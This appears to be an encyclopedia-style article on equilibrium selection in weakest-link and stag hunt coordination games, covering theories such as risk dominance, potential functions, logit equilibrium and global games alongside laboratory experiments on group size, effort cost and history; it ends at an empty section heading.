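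Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-In, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, notes that the theory remains coherent if risk dominance takes priority over payoff dominance. He compared both versions with the first choices of Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's large groups, whose c was 0.5. Payoff dominance correctly predicted 31% of these choices and risk dominance 2%, while random guessing would have been right 14% of the time. Risk dominance described where the groups ended up much better than payoff dominance did.

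Starting from an even chance does not lead to a single answer when partners are unequal. Harsanyi and Selten defined risk dominance through a "tracing procedure", in which players start from naive beliefs and work through one another's replies until their beliefs agree. In *Logarithmic Tracing and Equilibrium Selection in Asymmetric Coordination Games*, Dong and Zhang (2026) study a related procedure for games in which players get nothing unless they all choose the same action. Everyone starts by choosing at random, and the procedure follows the equilibrium as payoffs gradually gain weight. With two players, it leads to the action for which the sum of the square roots of their payoffs is largest.

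Suppose two partners can work on a project worth 16 to one and 1 to the other, or on a project worth 6 to each. The square roots of the payoffs add up to 5 for the first project and about 4.9 for the second, so the procedure selects the first. Risk dominance compares the products of the payoffs, 16 and 36, and selects the second.

### Larger groups and the potential function

According to Goeree and Holt, economists have not agreed on how to extend risk dominance to more players or more effort levels. They use a related idea that does extend, the potential function. It gives every combination of choices a single number, and when one player changes effort, the number changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. For the weakest-link game it is

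V = (smallest effort in the group) − c × (sum of everyone's efforts).

If three people choose efforts of 7, 7 and 3 and c is 0.5, V is 3 − 8.5 = −5.5. If the third person raises their effort to 5, V rises by 1 to −4.5, and that person's payoff also rises by 1, from 1.5 to 2.5.

At a common effort e, the group's efforts add up to n × e, so

V = e − nce = (1 − nc) × e.

V is largest at the highest effort if nc is below 1 and at the lowest if nc is above 1. If nc is exactly 1, all common efforts tie. For a pair, the threshold is c = 1/2, the same as for risk dominance. It falls to 1/4 for a group of four and 1/15 for a group of fifteen. The criterion never picks out an intermediate effort, because V otherwise rises or falls throughout the scale.

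The potential can be largest at the outcome that is worst for everybody, because it includes the shared output once and everyone's costs in full. The group's welfare at a common effort e is the sum of the players' payoffs, n(1 − c)e, which rises with e whenever c is below 1. Nash equilibrium does not require players to maximise the potential, and players who only make improving moves will stop at whichever common effort they reach first. The case for potential maximisation as a criterion rests mainly on what happens when players make errors.

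### Players who make errors

People misjudge payoffs, get bored and try things out. The logit rule is a common way to model this. Under it, a player may choose any action but chooses better ones more often. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(expected payoff/μ), where μ measures how error-prone the player is. As μ approaches zero, the player almost always picks the best action. As μ grows, the actions become closer to equally likely. In a logit equilibrium, the choice probabilities that players expect of one another match those the rule produces.

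In the two-player game with efforts 1 and 2, let p be the probability that each player chooses 2. Choosing 2 instead of 1 costs c and adds 1 to the minimum with probability p, so its average advantage is p − c. The logit equilibrium solves

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(p − c)/μ)).

With μ at 0.5, p is about 0.72 when c is 0.25 and about 0.28 when c is 0.75. If the partner's p had stayed at 0.72, raising c to 0.75 would have lowered the player's p only to about 0.48. But the partner also cuts back, which makes high effort even less worthwhile, and both end up at about 0.28.

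The mixed equilibria of the previous section predict the reverse, that players work hard more often when effort costs more. Goeree and Holt call that prediction perverse.

When effort can vary continuously, a little more effort raises the minimum only if everyone else is working harder. If F(e) is the probability that a given player's effort is at or below e, and f(e) is the corresponding density, the logit equilibrium satisfies

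μ f′(e) = f(e) × [(1 − F(e))^(n − 1) − c].

The term in square brackets is the average gain from a little more effort. Higher efforts become more common where it is positive and rarer where it is negative. It shrinks as c or n grows. Anderson, Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Minimum-effort coordination games*, proved that this equilibrium is unique, although the game without errors has infinitely many. With only two effort levels and small errors, there can still be several equilibria.

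Anderson and colleagues also showed that the logit equilibrium maximises a "stochastic potential", which is the expected potential plus a bonus, weighted by μ, for how spread out the choices are. As errors vanish, the bonus disappears and the equilibrium approaches the outcome that maximises the potential. The nc = 1 threshold can therefore be derived from a model of how error-prone players behave, as their errors become rare.

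With realistic errors, the change at the threshold is gradual. Goeree and Holt let efforts range from 110 to 170 and set μ at 7.4, estimated from experimental data. The model predicts that a pair's average effort will be 154 at c = 1/4 and 126 at c = 3/4. At c = 1/2, it predicts an average of 140, the middle of the range, for two players and 129 for three.

Players can reach an equilibrium without calculating it. *Noisy Directional Learning and the Logit Equilibrium* (Anderson, Goeree and Holt, 2004) models players who keep shifting their effort in whichever direction currently raises their payoff, move faster when the payoff difference is larger, and face random shocks. The logit equilibrium is the only distribution of choices that remains unchanged under this process. The process is stable in every game that has a potential function, including the weakest-link game.

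### Small doubts about other people's costs

The same threshold also follows from assuming that players never make errors but cannot see the payoffs perfectly. In a global game, the payoffs are random and each player observes them with a little noise. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, van Damme and Carlsson (1993) showed that in two-player, two-action games, players who repeatedly rule out inferior strategies are left with the risk-dominant action as the noise shrinks to zero. The version for larger groups goes back to *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1991).

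In *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty* (2002), Morris and Shin analyze a game in which each player either contributes or opts out. Opting out gives a payoff of 0. Contributing costs c and brings a prize of 1 if enough players contribute. Each player's cost has a common part, which nobody sees separately, and a small private part, so a player's own cost is a good but imperfect guide to the others' costs.

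When two players must both contribute to win a prize of 1, a player whose cost is above 1 opts out whatever the other does. If a player's cost is just below 1, there is about an even chance that the partner's cost is higher, and therefore above 1, so that the partner opts out. Contributing would cost almost 1 for at best an even chance of the prize, so this player opts out too. The same reasoning then applies to players with slightly lower costs, and so on down to a cost of 1/2, which an even chance of the prize just covers.

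Starting from the other end, players whose cost is below 0 enjoy the work and contribute whatever their partner does. A player whose cost is just above 0 then has about an even chance of a contributing partner, so contributing is worthwhile. The same reasoning applies to each higher cost up to 1/2. Players therefore contribute if their cost is below 1/2 and opt out if it is above.

With n players, imagine someone whose cost is exactly at the cutoff. Their cost is equally likely to rank anywhere in the group, from cheapest to dearest, and the people with lower costs are the ones who contribute. Every number of contributors among the others, from 0 to n − 1, is therefore equally likely. If everyone is needed, only one of these n possibilities brings the prize, and contributing pays if

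1/n > c, or v/n > c for a prize of v.

With a prize of 1 this is again nc < 1.

In Morris and Shin's calculation, the size of the private differences cancels out, so even when everyone's costs are almost identical and everyone knows it, a player at the cutoff is just as unsure how many others will contribute. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, call such beliefs "diffuse". A player with diffuse beliefs is still more optimistic about everyone contributing than one who treats each colleague as an independent coin toss. In a group of four, the first player gives a 1/4 chance to all three others contributing, and the second gives it 1/8.

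When only a fraction of a large group has to contribute, the cost must be below 1 minus that fraction. Morris and Shin apply this to a thought experiment by the economist Lawrence Summers. Each of many lenders has $10 with a borrower. A lender who stays earns $1 if the borrower survives and loses the $10 if not, while a lender who withdraws now neither gains nor loses. Summers thought the equilibrium in which everyone stays would be much more robust if the borrower could survive up to a third of the lenders withdrawing than if a single withdrawal meant bankruptcy.

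In the terms of the contribution game, staying has a cost of 10/11, which is above the cutoff of 1/3, so the theory predicts that everyone withdraws. It would predict that they stay only if the possible gain were more than $20.

The result depends on what kind of doubt players have. If everybody knows the common part of the cost and is unsure only about private differences, a player's own cost gives no information about anyone else's, and Morris and Shin find that both equilibria return. Crawford objects that the long chain of reasoning behind the result goes far beyond the strategic thinking that participants in experiments usually show. Even so, *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty in Coordination Games* (2009) found that the global-game choice was a good recommendation for actual players, given how the others behaved.

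### Replying to the last round

Groups that meet repeatedly can use what happened last time to predict what will happen next. Crawford's example is a faculty meeting that cannot start until everyone is there. All the members would like it to start on time, but nobody likes waiting, so each tries to arrive just when the last colleague does. Arriving earlier counts as more effort, and the last person to arrive determines when the meeting starts.

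Suppose the last meeting started ten minutes late. The best reply is to come ten minutes late to the next one, and if everyone does that, every later meeting will start ten minutes late too. Crawford proves that when players all move part or all of the way towards the last result, and their responses do not otherwise differ, the result never changes. Goeree and Holt point out that the cost of effort, c, makes no difference, because the best reply to the others' minimum effort is to match it for any c between 0 and 1. Exact best replies can therefore explain why a group gets stuck, but not why effort falls to the lowest level or why it falls further when effort costs more.

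Real colleagues do not all respond alike. Suppose fifteen people aim for ten past and arrive up to two minutes early or late. The last will probably arrive at about twelve past, so next time people aim for that. The start drifts later and later, although nobody wants it to. It drifts faster in a bigger group, because the last of fifteen people is likely to be later than the last of three. If the meeting could start once half the members had arrived, early and late arrivals would roughly cancel out and the start would hardly move.

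In Crawford's learning model, in its simplest form, a player's new effort is

β × (last round's result) + (1 − β) × (own last effort) + (a random shock),

where β lies between 0 and 1. The shocks stand for players' different guesses about one another, and they shrink as players get better at predicting the group. While the shocks last, they push the minimum down. Once they have died away, the group stays wherever it has got to. The model therefore gives a range of possible final outcomes with a probability for each, and where a group starts affects where it finishes.

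This realism makes the model depend on data. Crawford estimates the size of the shocks and the speed of adjustment from experiments, and argues that theory alone cannot supply them. He quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who compared purely theoretical accounts of coordination to trying to prove by formal deduction that a joke is "bound to be funny".

How people learn can also affect which equilibrium they reach. *Individual and Cultural Learning in Stag Hunt* finds that players settle on cooperation more often through cultural learning than through learning in which each person forms beliefs about the others.

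### Doing better than the others

Crawford's earlier paper, introduced in the first section, uses John Maynard Smith's concept of evolutionary stability from biology. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if it earns more than any rare newcomer's strategy once the whole population uses it. Suppose fifteen players all give an effort of 7 at c = 0.5, so that each gets 3.5. If one of them drops to 6, the minimum also falls to 6, and that player gets 3 while the others get 2.5.

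The drop lowered the player's payoff by 0.5 but left the player 0.5 ahead of everyone else. If strategies spread when their users do better than others, effort 6 will spread, then 5, and so on down to the lowest effort, the only one that can't be undercut. This holds for any group size and any c between 0 and 1.

If the population instead plays in random pairs, someone who drops to a lower effort hurts only one partner, and most of the population carries on as before. With N people in the population, every common effort is stable as long as

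N > 1 + 1/(1 − c).

At c = 0.5 a population of four is enough, and at c = 0.9 it takes twelve.

The argument suits players who copy whoever is doing best. It is less suited to players who try to raise their own payoff, because they would notice that dropping to 6 had cost them money. Crawford treats it as an analogy. He is cautious because the highest effort would become evolutionarily stable if the rules let a few people shirk without harming the rest, yet he doubts that people would then behave very differently.

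### Rare mistakes in the long run

In 1993 Kandori, Mailath and Rob, and separately Young, asked which equilibrium a population plays most often if its members usually choose best replies but occasionally make mistakes. If thirty of the men from the rowing example are paired at random in each round, rowing is the best reply when more than two thirds of them are rowing. If everyone rows, about ten men must rest by mistake in the same round before resting becomes the better choice, but if everyone rests, about twenty must row by mistake before rowing does. When mistakes are rare, twenty in one round are far less likely than ten, so in the long run the population rests nearly all the time.

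In simple games played in random pairs, this method picks the risk-dominant equilibrium. When the whole group plays one weakest-link game, a single downward mistake lowers the minimum, and the others follow it down. The minimum rises again only if everyone errs upwards at the same time. Crawford shows that the lowest effort is then the long-run outcome for any group size.

The long run can take a very long time to arrive. If each of thirty men makes a mistake 1% of the time, the chance that exactly ten do so in the same round is about 2.5 in ten trillion. A population that starts out rowing will therefore keep rowing for longer than anyone could observe. Crawford remarks that no amount of real data can refute a prediction about the long run.

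The method also assumes that all mistakes are about equally likely. Bergin and Lipman showed in 1996 that if the chance of a mistake depends on what the population is currently doing, any of the equilibria can be the long-run outcome, given suitable probabilities. The logit rule is one way to choose the probabilities. It makes mistakes rarer when they lose the player more payoff.

### Attitudes to risk

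The calculations so far assume that players care only about their average payoff. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, replace the average with

(1/β) × log(average of exp(β × payoff)),

where β now measures a taste for risk. A positive β gives extra weight to good outcomes, a negative β gives extra weight to bad ones, and as β approaches 0 the formula becomes the ordinary average. They then count the mistakes needed to leave each equilibrium, as before, in a two-action game with random pairs.

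Applied to the rowers, their formula says that rowing is the best reply when the share of men rowing is above

(y + 1)/(y² + y + 1), where y = exp(β).

At β = 0 this threshold is two thirds, as in the first section. It falls to one half at a β of about 0.48, and at higher β the long-run outcome of a large population switches from everyone resting to everyone rowing. A man with a β of 0.48 has a strong taste for risk, since he thinks an even chance of 3 or nothing is as good as a certain 2, although the gamble is worth only 1.5 on average. A man with a β of −0.48 would row only if he expected at least about 81% of the others to row.

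A sufficiently risk-averse population also switches the other way, to low effort, even when high effort is risk-dominant. The long-run outcome is independent of risk attitudes only if one equilibrium has both the higher payoff and the better worst case. In the first section's rowing game, that would require a lone rower to get at least as much as a man who rests while his partner rows. A weakest-link game never meets this condition, because a player who makes an effort alone always gets less than one who makes none. The theorem assumes that everyone has the same β, and the population size it requires grows without limit near the switching point.

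### Where the theories disagree

In the following table each group plays one weakest-link game together, repeatedly where the theory involves learning.

| Theory | Three people, c = 0.1 | Fifteen people, c = 0.5 | What it assumes about players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff dominance | Highest effort | Highest effort | Each trusts all the others to pick the best equilibrium |
| Potential function | Highest | Lowest | Nothing directly; small logit errors lead to the same outcome |
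| Global games | Highest | Lowest | They reason through many steps about one another's doubts |
| Logit equilibrium | Mostly high | Mostly low | They make errors, but costly errors less often |
| Exact best replies | Stays at the first minimum | Stays at the first minimum | They all expect the last result again |
| Evolutionary stability | Lowest | Lowest | They copy whoever does better |
| Rare, equally likely mistakes | Lowest in the long run | Lowest in the long run | They reply to the last round and occasionally slip |
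| Learning with shrinking shocks | Some drift down from the start | Strong drift down | They learn, each a little differently |

If a group of fifteen falls to the lowest effort at c = 0.5, that is evidence against payoff dominance and exact best replies, but it doesn't distinguish between most of the other theories. A group of three at c = 0.1 is a better test. There nc is 0.3, so the theories based on the nc threshold predict high effort, while the theory based on counting rare mistakes predicts the lowest. Goeree and Holt chose costs on both sides of nc = 1 partly for this reason.

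The theories also differ about whether a group already at the lowest effort would recover if the cost of effort, c, fell. Under the logit equilibrium it would, because players would lose less by choosing a higher effort in error, so each player would gradually meet more of these choices. If players make exact best replies, the group would stay at the lowest effort until something changed what its members expect of one another, because the best reply to a minimum of 1 is still 1 when c falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

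## Laboratory experiments on weakest-link and stag hunt games

Economists test these theories by paying people, usually students, to play the games in a laboratory. The experimenter sets the payoffs and therefore knows the equilibria. In the basic experiments, players know the rules but cannot talk to one another, so if a group fails to reach its best equilibrium, the most likely reason is that players were unsure what the others would do.

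### Large groups and pairs

The most influential of these experiments is the one that Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) reported in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Groups of 14 to 16 undergraduates at Texas A&M University played a weakest-link game for ten rounds. Each player chose an effort from 1 to 7, and after each round the experimenters announced the lowest choice. In dollars, a player's payoff for the round was

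0.60 + 0.20 × (smallest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

A unit of effort costs half of what a unit of the group minimum is worth, so c is 0.5. These are some of the payoffs:

| Own effort | Group minimum is 7 | Group minimum is 4 | Group minimum is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| 4 | – | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | $0.70 |

Each player earns $1.30 if everyone chooses 7 and $0.70 if everyone chooses 1. A player who chooses 7 earns only $0.10 if even one other player chooses 1, while choosing 1 guarantees $0.70.

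According to Crawford's summary of the results, few players began at the lowest effort, but by the tenth round 72% had reached it, and it was the most common choice in every group. Players could earn from $5.74 to $35.30 in a typical two-hour session, so the stakes were not trivial. In a few groups the experimenters announced everybody's choices instead of just the lowest, and this seems to have made little difference.

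Some of the groups then played five rounds in which effort was free (c = 0). In the first of these rounds 84% of the players chose 7, and by the fifth 96% did, so they had evidently understood the game all along. These groups recovered from the lowest effort once effort was free, but a smaller cut in its cost might not have been enough, because at c = 0 a player loses nothing by choosing 7, whatever the others do.

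When the experimenters restored the cost, the players could have earned $1.30 each per round by carrying on as before. Instead, 84% of them reached the lowest effort within five rounds.

Finally, the experimenters split some of the groups into pairs and kept the payoffs the same. When partners stayed together, 90% of players reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When partners changed every round, choices showed no clear trend. The table compares all four results with the threshold from the previous section, which favours high effort when nc (the number of players times c) is below 1 and low effort when it is above 1.

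| Players | c | nc | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of 14 to 16 | 0.5 | 7 to 8 | 72% at the lowest effort by round ten |
| Groups of 14 to 16 | 0 | 0 | 96% at the highest effort by round five |
| Pairs, new partner each round | 0.5 | 1 | No clear trend |
| Pairs, same partner throughout | 0.5 | 1 | 90% at the highest effort within seven rounds |

The threshold correctly predicts behavior in the large groups, though Goeree and Holt call the values of nc in those groups rather extreme. In a pair with c = 0.5, the threshold favors no common effort level over another, which fits the finding that effort drifted in no clear direction when partners changed.

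It doesn't explain the fixed pairs, because it treats each round as a separate game. A player in a fixed pair can try to lead the partner upwards. If both are choosing 1 and one switches to 7, that player earns $0.10 instead of $0.70 in that round. If the partner then follows, both earn $1.30 instead of $0.70 in every later round, so one round of joint effort repays the loss. In a group of fifteen, all fourteen others would have to follow. Crawford thinks players tried to influence one another only in the fixed pairs. *When and Why?*, a survey by Devetag and Ortmann (2006), reports that Clark and Sefton (2001) found signs of the same motive in a stag hunt. In the first round, before anyone could have learned about a partner, 60% of players with a fixed partner took the risky action, compared with 30% of those whose partners would change.

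Other experiments tested group sizes between two and fourteen. The fixed pairs in Texas ended with an average effort of 6.39. Knez and Camerer (1994) found final averages of 4.05 in groups of three and 1.52 in groups of six, and Cachon and Camerer (1996) found 2.06 in groups of nine. Most of the drop in effort from adding people therefore occurs by the time a group has six members.

### Changing only the cost of effort

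Van Huyck and colleagues compared an effort cost of 0.5 with no cost, but removing the cost also changes the equilibria. Goeree and Holt wanted to vary the cost without changing the equilibria. They recruited six groups of ten students at the University of Virginia and paired them at random in each of ten rounds. Each player chose an effort from 110 to 170, a range without an obvious round number to settle on, and earned, in cents, the lower of the pair's two efforts minus c times their own effort. The cost c was 1/4 in three groups and 3/4 in the other three.

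If both players choose 170, each earns 127.5 cents at the low cost and 42.5 cents at the high cost. If one chooses 170 and the other 110, the player who chose 170 earns 67.5 cents at the low cost and loses 17.5 cents at the high cost. Players who simply chose the best reply to the last round's choices would behave the same at both costs.

All six groups began near the middle of the range, and by the fifth round effort in the two treatments had diverged. Over the last three rounds, average effort was 159 at the low cost and 126 at the high cost. In those rounds, every low-cost choice was above 140 and nearly all high-cost choices were below it. If cost made no difference, the three low-cost groups would have ranked highest by chance one time in twenty.

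These averages are close to the logit equilibrium's predictions of 154 and 126, but Goeree and Holt estimated the model's error parameter from the same final rounds. The model also doesn't predict differences between groups with identical payoffs. The three high-cost groups finished at 131, 112 and 135. The group that finished at 112 made more extreme choices in its first few rounds, and Goeree and Holt suspect this made its members more pessimistic. Two other groups played for twenty rounds, and their averages stopped moving towards the ends of the range after the sixth or seventh.

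For a fairer test, Goeree and Holt kept the same error parameter but used groups of three, which they reshuffled each round. They set c at 1/10 in one session (nc = 0.3) and at 1/2 in another (nc = 1.5). Effort began between 140 and 150 in both sessions. It then fell in the high-cost session and ended close to the predicted 129. In the low-cost session it climbed to 170 by about the seventh round and stayed there, well above the predicted 154.

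The low-cost session matches the test case from the previous section, and its result favours the theories based on the nc threshold over evolutionary stability and the theory of rare mistakes. This is only one session, and about ten rounds are a weak test of a theory about the very long run, but nothing in the session suggests that players try to come out ahead of one another.

Cost also mattered when the middle effort of three, rather than the lowest, set the result. Average effort ended at 157 when c = 0.1, about 137 at 0.4 and 113 at 0.6. A Caltech thesis, *Organizational and Financial Economics*, reports that higher costs also make play in the weakest-link game settle faster. Average profit in its experiment was lowest at middling costs, probably because people give up quickly when effort is very expensive and so waste less on effort that others don't match.

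### Stag hunts and the basin of attraction

A stag hunt has two players and two actions, so it is easier to vary than a game with seven or more effort levels. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) first combined data from eight earlier experiments, with 970 participants in all. In each experiment, players could not talk and changed partners between rounds.

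In a well-known stag hunt from Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross (1992), each player earns 1,000 points if both exert effort, nothing for exerting effort alone, and 800 for withholding, whatever the partner does. Effort is the better choice only if the partner's chance of withholding is below 0.2, so effort's basin of attraction is 0.2. Withholding is risk-dominant, and most players withheld. This result helped convince economists that people choose the risk-dominant action.

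In the combined data, risk dominance did not fully determine whether groups withheld effort. Some groups reached full joint effort by the eighth round although withholding was risk-dominant, while others facing games of the same type reached none. Effort tended to be higher in games with larger basins, and this relationship was stronger in the eighth round than in the first. But 72% of the earlier designs had basins between 1/5 and 1/3, so most of the scale was almost untested.

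Dal Bó and colleagues therefore ran a new experiment that covered a much wider range of payoffs. Seventy undergraduates at Brown University each played sixteen stag hunts side by side on one screen, for fifteen rounds, with a new partner in every round. Players always earned 90 points each if both worked and 60 each if both withheld effort. The games differed in what a player earned for withholding effort while the partner worked, and in what the partner earned for working alone.

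In the game where those payoffs are 45 and 30, a player whose partner works loses 45 by withholding, getting 45 instead of 90. A player whose partner withholds loses 30 by working, getting 30 instead of 60. The basin of effort is therefore 45/(45 + 30) = 0.6. The table gives the percentage of players who chose effort in the last round, with the basin in brackets.

| | Working alone pays 40 | Pays 30 | Pays 20 | Pays 10 |
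|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Withholding on a working partner pays 85** | 50% (0.20) | 21% (0.14) | 11% (0.11) | 9% (0.09) |
| **Pays 65** | 84% (0.56) | 36% (0.45) | 20% (0.38) | 10% (0.33) |
| **Pays 45** | 96% (0.69) | 80% (0.60) | 40% (0.53) | 19% (0.47) |
| **Pays 25** | 97% (0.76) | 96% (0.68) | 91% (0.62) | 57% (0.57) |

Effort is risk-dominant in the eight games where its basin of attraction exceeds one half, but this did not guarantee that most players chose it. In the game with a basin of 0.53, only 40% chose effort, compared with half in the game with a basin of 0.20. Groups facing the same payoffs also reached different outcomes. In the game with a basin of 0.57, effort rose above 90% in one session and fell below 20% in another.

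Basin size predicts effort better than a yes-or-no test of risk dominance because it also distinguishes between games on the same side of one half. Effort rose steeply with basin size among games with basins above one half, but basin size made little difference below that point. It still predicts only a general tendency, not what a particular group will do.

Dal Bó and colleagues found that participants who played only one of the sixteen games chose effort more often than those who played all sixteen. When people played only a game with a basin of 0.38, effort became more common with experience and reached a high level. The researchers suspected that sixteen games were too much to think about, so they tested single games with five actions instead of two, but people behaved much as they had with two. A better clue was that, in the first round, people were more likely to choose effort in a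 game if the games around it on the screen had large basins, as though confidence had carried over between games. By the last round this effect was no longer statistically clear.

The basin doesn't account for attitudes to risk. To check whether risk aversion was distorting the results, the researchers had another seventy people play the sixteen games for a chance of winning $35 instead of for money directly. Each point added one percentage point to that chance, so someone who earned 60 points had a 60% chance of winning. Under the standard theory of choice, even a very cautious person should then try to earn as many points as possible on average, because only the chance of winning matters.

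Paying people in chances had almost no effect on their choices, which differed significantly in three of the sixteen games in the first round and in none by the last. If ordinary risk aversion lowered effort as it does in Mohammadi and colleagues' model, this form of payment should have raised effort, but it did not.

### How common is failure?

The collapse of the large groups in Texas is easy to reproduce. In their survey, Devetag and Ortmann list several teams that got the same result using the same payoff table with 6 to 14 players, and others that got it with similar tables. But they disagree with the lesson many economists drew from it, and conclude that coordination failure is probably "the exception rather than the rule", both inside and outside the laboratory.

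Their case relies on how much the results depend on experimental design. Berninghaus and Ehrhart (1998) spread roughly the same earnings over more rounds, so players risked less money by trying a high effort in any one round, and play became more efficient, though not fully efficient. Van Huyck, Battalio and Rankin (2001) offered 101 effort levels instead of seven, and players raised their effort in small steps. But the result in that experiment did not depend on the lowest effort, so one low-effort player could not hold everyone back.

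The most striking success came in a stag hunt that Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio published in 2000. Players in groups of eight met one another repeatedly over 75 rounds. Joint effort paid 1 and effort alone paid 0, but the safe payoff from withholding was drawn at random between 0 and 1 each round. The experimenters also shuffled the labels of the two actions, so players could not rely on pressing the same button each time. Even when the safe payoff was above 0.5, which made withholding risk-dominant, about 90% of choices in the last ten rounds were for effort. When it was below 0.5, nearly all were.

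Devetag and Ortmann think that players in this experiment had to find a general principle because they never faced quite the same game twice. The players were also told at the start that they would stay with the same seven people, so each could expect to meet every other player about ten times. Similarly, Dal Bó and colleagues noticed that among the earlier stag hunts with a basin of 0.2, effort was more common in experiments where the same two people could expect to meet more often.

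Devetag and Ortmann argue that the things that raise effort, such as talk, repeated meetings and payoffs that vary a little, also exist outside the laboratory. The simplest experiments leave them out, so real groups should fail less often.

This is a reasonable guess, but a survey of experiments cannot establish it, as the survey itself acknowledges. Experimenters choose designs because they are interesting, not because they are typical, so counting successes across designs does not show how often real groups succeed. Many of the successes also come from remedies that experimenters added on purpose, which shows that the problem can be fixed but not that it is rare. One suggested remedy, longer or continuous play, has held up poorly. Leng and colleagues (2018) and Gärtner and colleagues (2023) found that it does not by itself prevent failure in weakest-link games.

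The survey shows that one payoff table is not enough to generalise from. Coordination reliably fails in a narrower setting, where the group is large, its output depends only on the lowest effort, effort costs about half of what it can return, and players cannot communicate.

### Does a bad history trap a group?

A group that has been idle may stay idle because each member expects the others to do what they did last week. But the group may also have become idle for reasons that still hold, such as having unusually cautious members. In that case its history is a symptom, and erasing it would not help.

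The clearest sign of a trap comes from a second experiment by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, published in 1991. Groups of nine earned more when their median effort was higher, and members lost money by straying from the median. In all twelve sessions, the median was the same in the last round as in the first. A group that started at 4 stayed at 4, although every member would have preferred 7. By contrast, Crawford saw no dependence on history in the large weakest-link groups, because they fell to the lowest effort wherever they began. Even the groups that had just reached 7 when effort was free fell again.

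Al-Ubaydli (2009), in *How large looms the ghost of the past?*, tried to separate the effect of a group's history from the effect of the people who had made it. In his seven-player game, choosing effort paid $5 if most of the group chose it too and $1 if not, while withholding paid $3 for certain. After two rounds, one player left and the other six split into two groups of three for a last round.

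When all seven players were human, past play seemed to determine what a group did next. Six of the twelve small groups came from groups that had settled on effort, and six from groups that had settled on withholding. All twelve continued to play as they had before.

In the other version, four of the seven players were computers. They all made the same random choice and repeated it in the second round. Because the computers were a majority, their choice determined whether the three humans had a good or a bad history. The humans knew all this. They then played the last round without the computers. All nine groups with a good history chose effort. Of the ten with a bad history, seven recovered and three kept withholding effort.

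History still had some effect, since 100% of groups reached the good outcome after a good start and 70% did after a bad one. But the difference was 30 percentage points, compared with the 100 estimated from the naturally formed groups. Al-Ubaydli concluded that ordinary experiments overstate the effect of history more than threefold.

The figures come from small samples, and the 30-point gap is only weakly significant. The humans also knew that chance had picked the computers' choices, so a bad history told them nothing about the other two people. In a natural group, a bad history shows that most colleagues were unwilling to take the risk last time, which may trap the group even if its members are ordinary people. The experiment shows that three people deciding by majority can easily overcome a bad history that carries no information, but not that fifteen people in a weakest-link game could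 overcome an informative one.

Al-Ubaydli favors the explanation that cautious people end up in bad equilibria. He estimated each player's attitude to risk from choices between lotteries. In the all-human groups, the people who chose effort in the first round were less risk-averse than those who withheld it. By his estimates, the average person who chose effort would have valued a 50% chance of $30 at about $11, compared with about $8 for the average person who withheld it. The gap was similar in the groups with computers.

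Al-Ubaydli's result seems to contradict that of Dal Bó and colleagues, who found that risk attitudes did not matter, but the two experiments asked different questions. Al-Ubaydli measured people's existing risk attitudes, while Dal Bó and colleagues tried to make them irrelevant by paying people in lottery chances. People who dislike lotteries may also be wary of strangers, which this payment method would not change. The method is also open to doubt, and Devetag and Ortmann call its use in early stag hunt experiments "laudable but problematic". Al-Ubaydli describes his evidence on risk as suggestive, since he did not control which players were cautious.

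### Depending on only some of the others

In a standard weakest-link game, every player depends on every other player. In real organisations, dependence often runs only one way, as when a painter depends on the plasterer but the plasterer doesn't depend on the painter.

Suppose six people stand in a line, and each one's payoff depends on the lower of their own effort and that of the person in front. The first person's payoff depends only on their own effort, so they do best by giving the highest effort. The second person can work this out and should match it, and so on down the line. The only equilibrium is for everyone to give the highest effort. If the first person's payoff also depends on the last person's effort, the line becomes a circle. Each person's best choice then depends indirectly on itself, and every common level of effort is an equilibrium again, including the lowest.

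Experimenters in Sydney tested this with fixed groups over ten rounds. Players chose efforts from 1 to 7, and c was 2/3. In some groups each player depended only on the person in front, and in others on everyone in front. The table shows the average effort in the last round for groups of six.

| | Line | Same line, with the first player depending on the last |
|---|---|---|
| **Each player depends on the one in front** | 6.52 | 4.90 |
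| **Each player depends on everyone in front** | 6.72 | 2.08 |

When players already depended on many others, one extra link turned near-perfect effort into near-total failure. Size did not matter in the lines. In two groups of twelve, where each player depended on everyone in front, all the players ended at 7. The length of a simple circle didn't matter much either. Circles of two, three, four and six people all finished with averages between 4.1 and 4.9.

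In an ordinary weakest-link game, a bigger group brings both longer chains of doubt and more people whose slip can hurt each member. These results suggest that bigger groups do worse mainly because of the second effect, the larger number of people who can hurt each member. The experimenters also tested whether the lines did well only because they contained one person who could always be relied on to choose 7. Adding such a person to the circles did not help.

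So a manager might do better to remove a circular dependency than to encourage everyone in it. But people often depend on one another because it makes the work better, and the experiment doesn't account for losing that benefit.

*Minimum Effort Games on Networks* (Harkins, 2016) analyses games in which linked players always depend on each other. Each player chooses one effort level for all their links, and each link gives both players a payoff equal to the lower of their two efforts. Effort x costs x²/2, so each additional unit costs more than the last. Zero effort by all players is an equilibrium on every such network, because a player who is the only one to exert effort gains nothing from any link.

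The best equilibrium depends on how tightly people are connected. Harkins proves that each person's effort in it equals the largest number k for which they belong to a cluster whose members all have at least k links within the cluster. In a ring of ten friends, everyone has two links, so everyone can give an effort of 2 and earn 2. If one friendship ends, the ring becomes a line, and the person at each end has only one link and cuts back to 1. Their neighbours then have only one friend giving 2, so they cut back too, and this continues until all ten are at 1. Each of the eight people in the middle now earns 1.5, although none of them has lost a friend.

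Harkins adds that the equilibrium without effort is fragile in this model. If one person gives an effort of 1, the neighbours gain by matching it, and the effort spreads along the links. This recovery depends on the assumption that each link is valuable enough to justify effort on its own. In the Texas game, a player who matches one hard-working colleague gains nothing until everyone else has joined in.

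### Investing in a team

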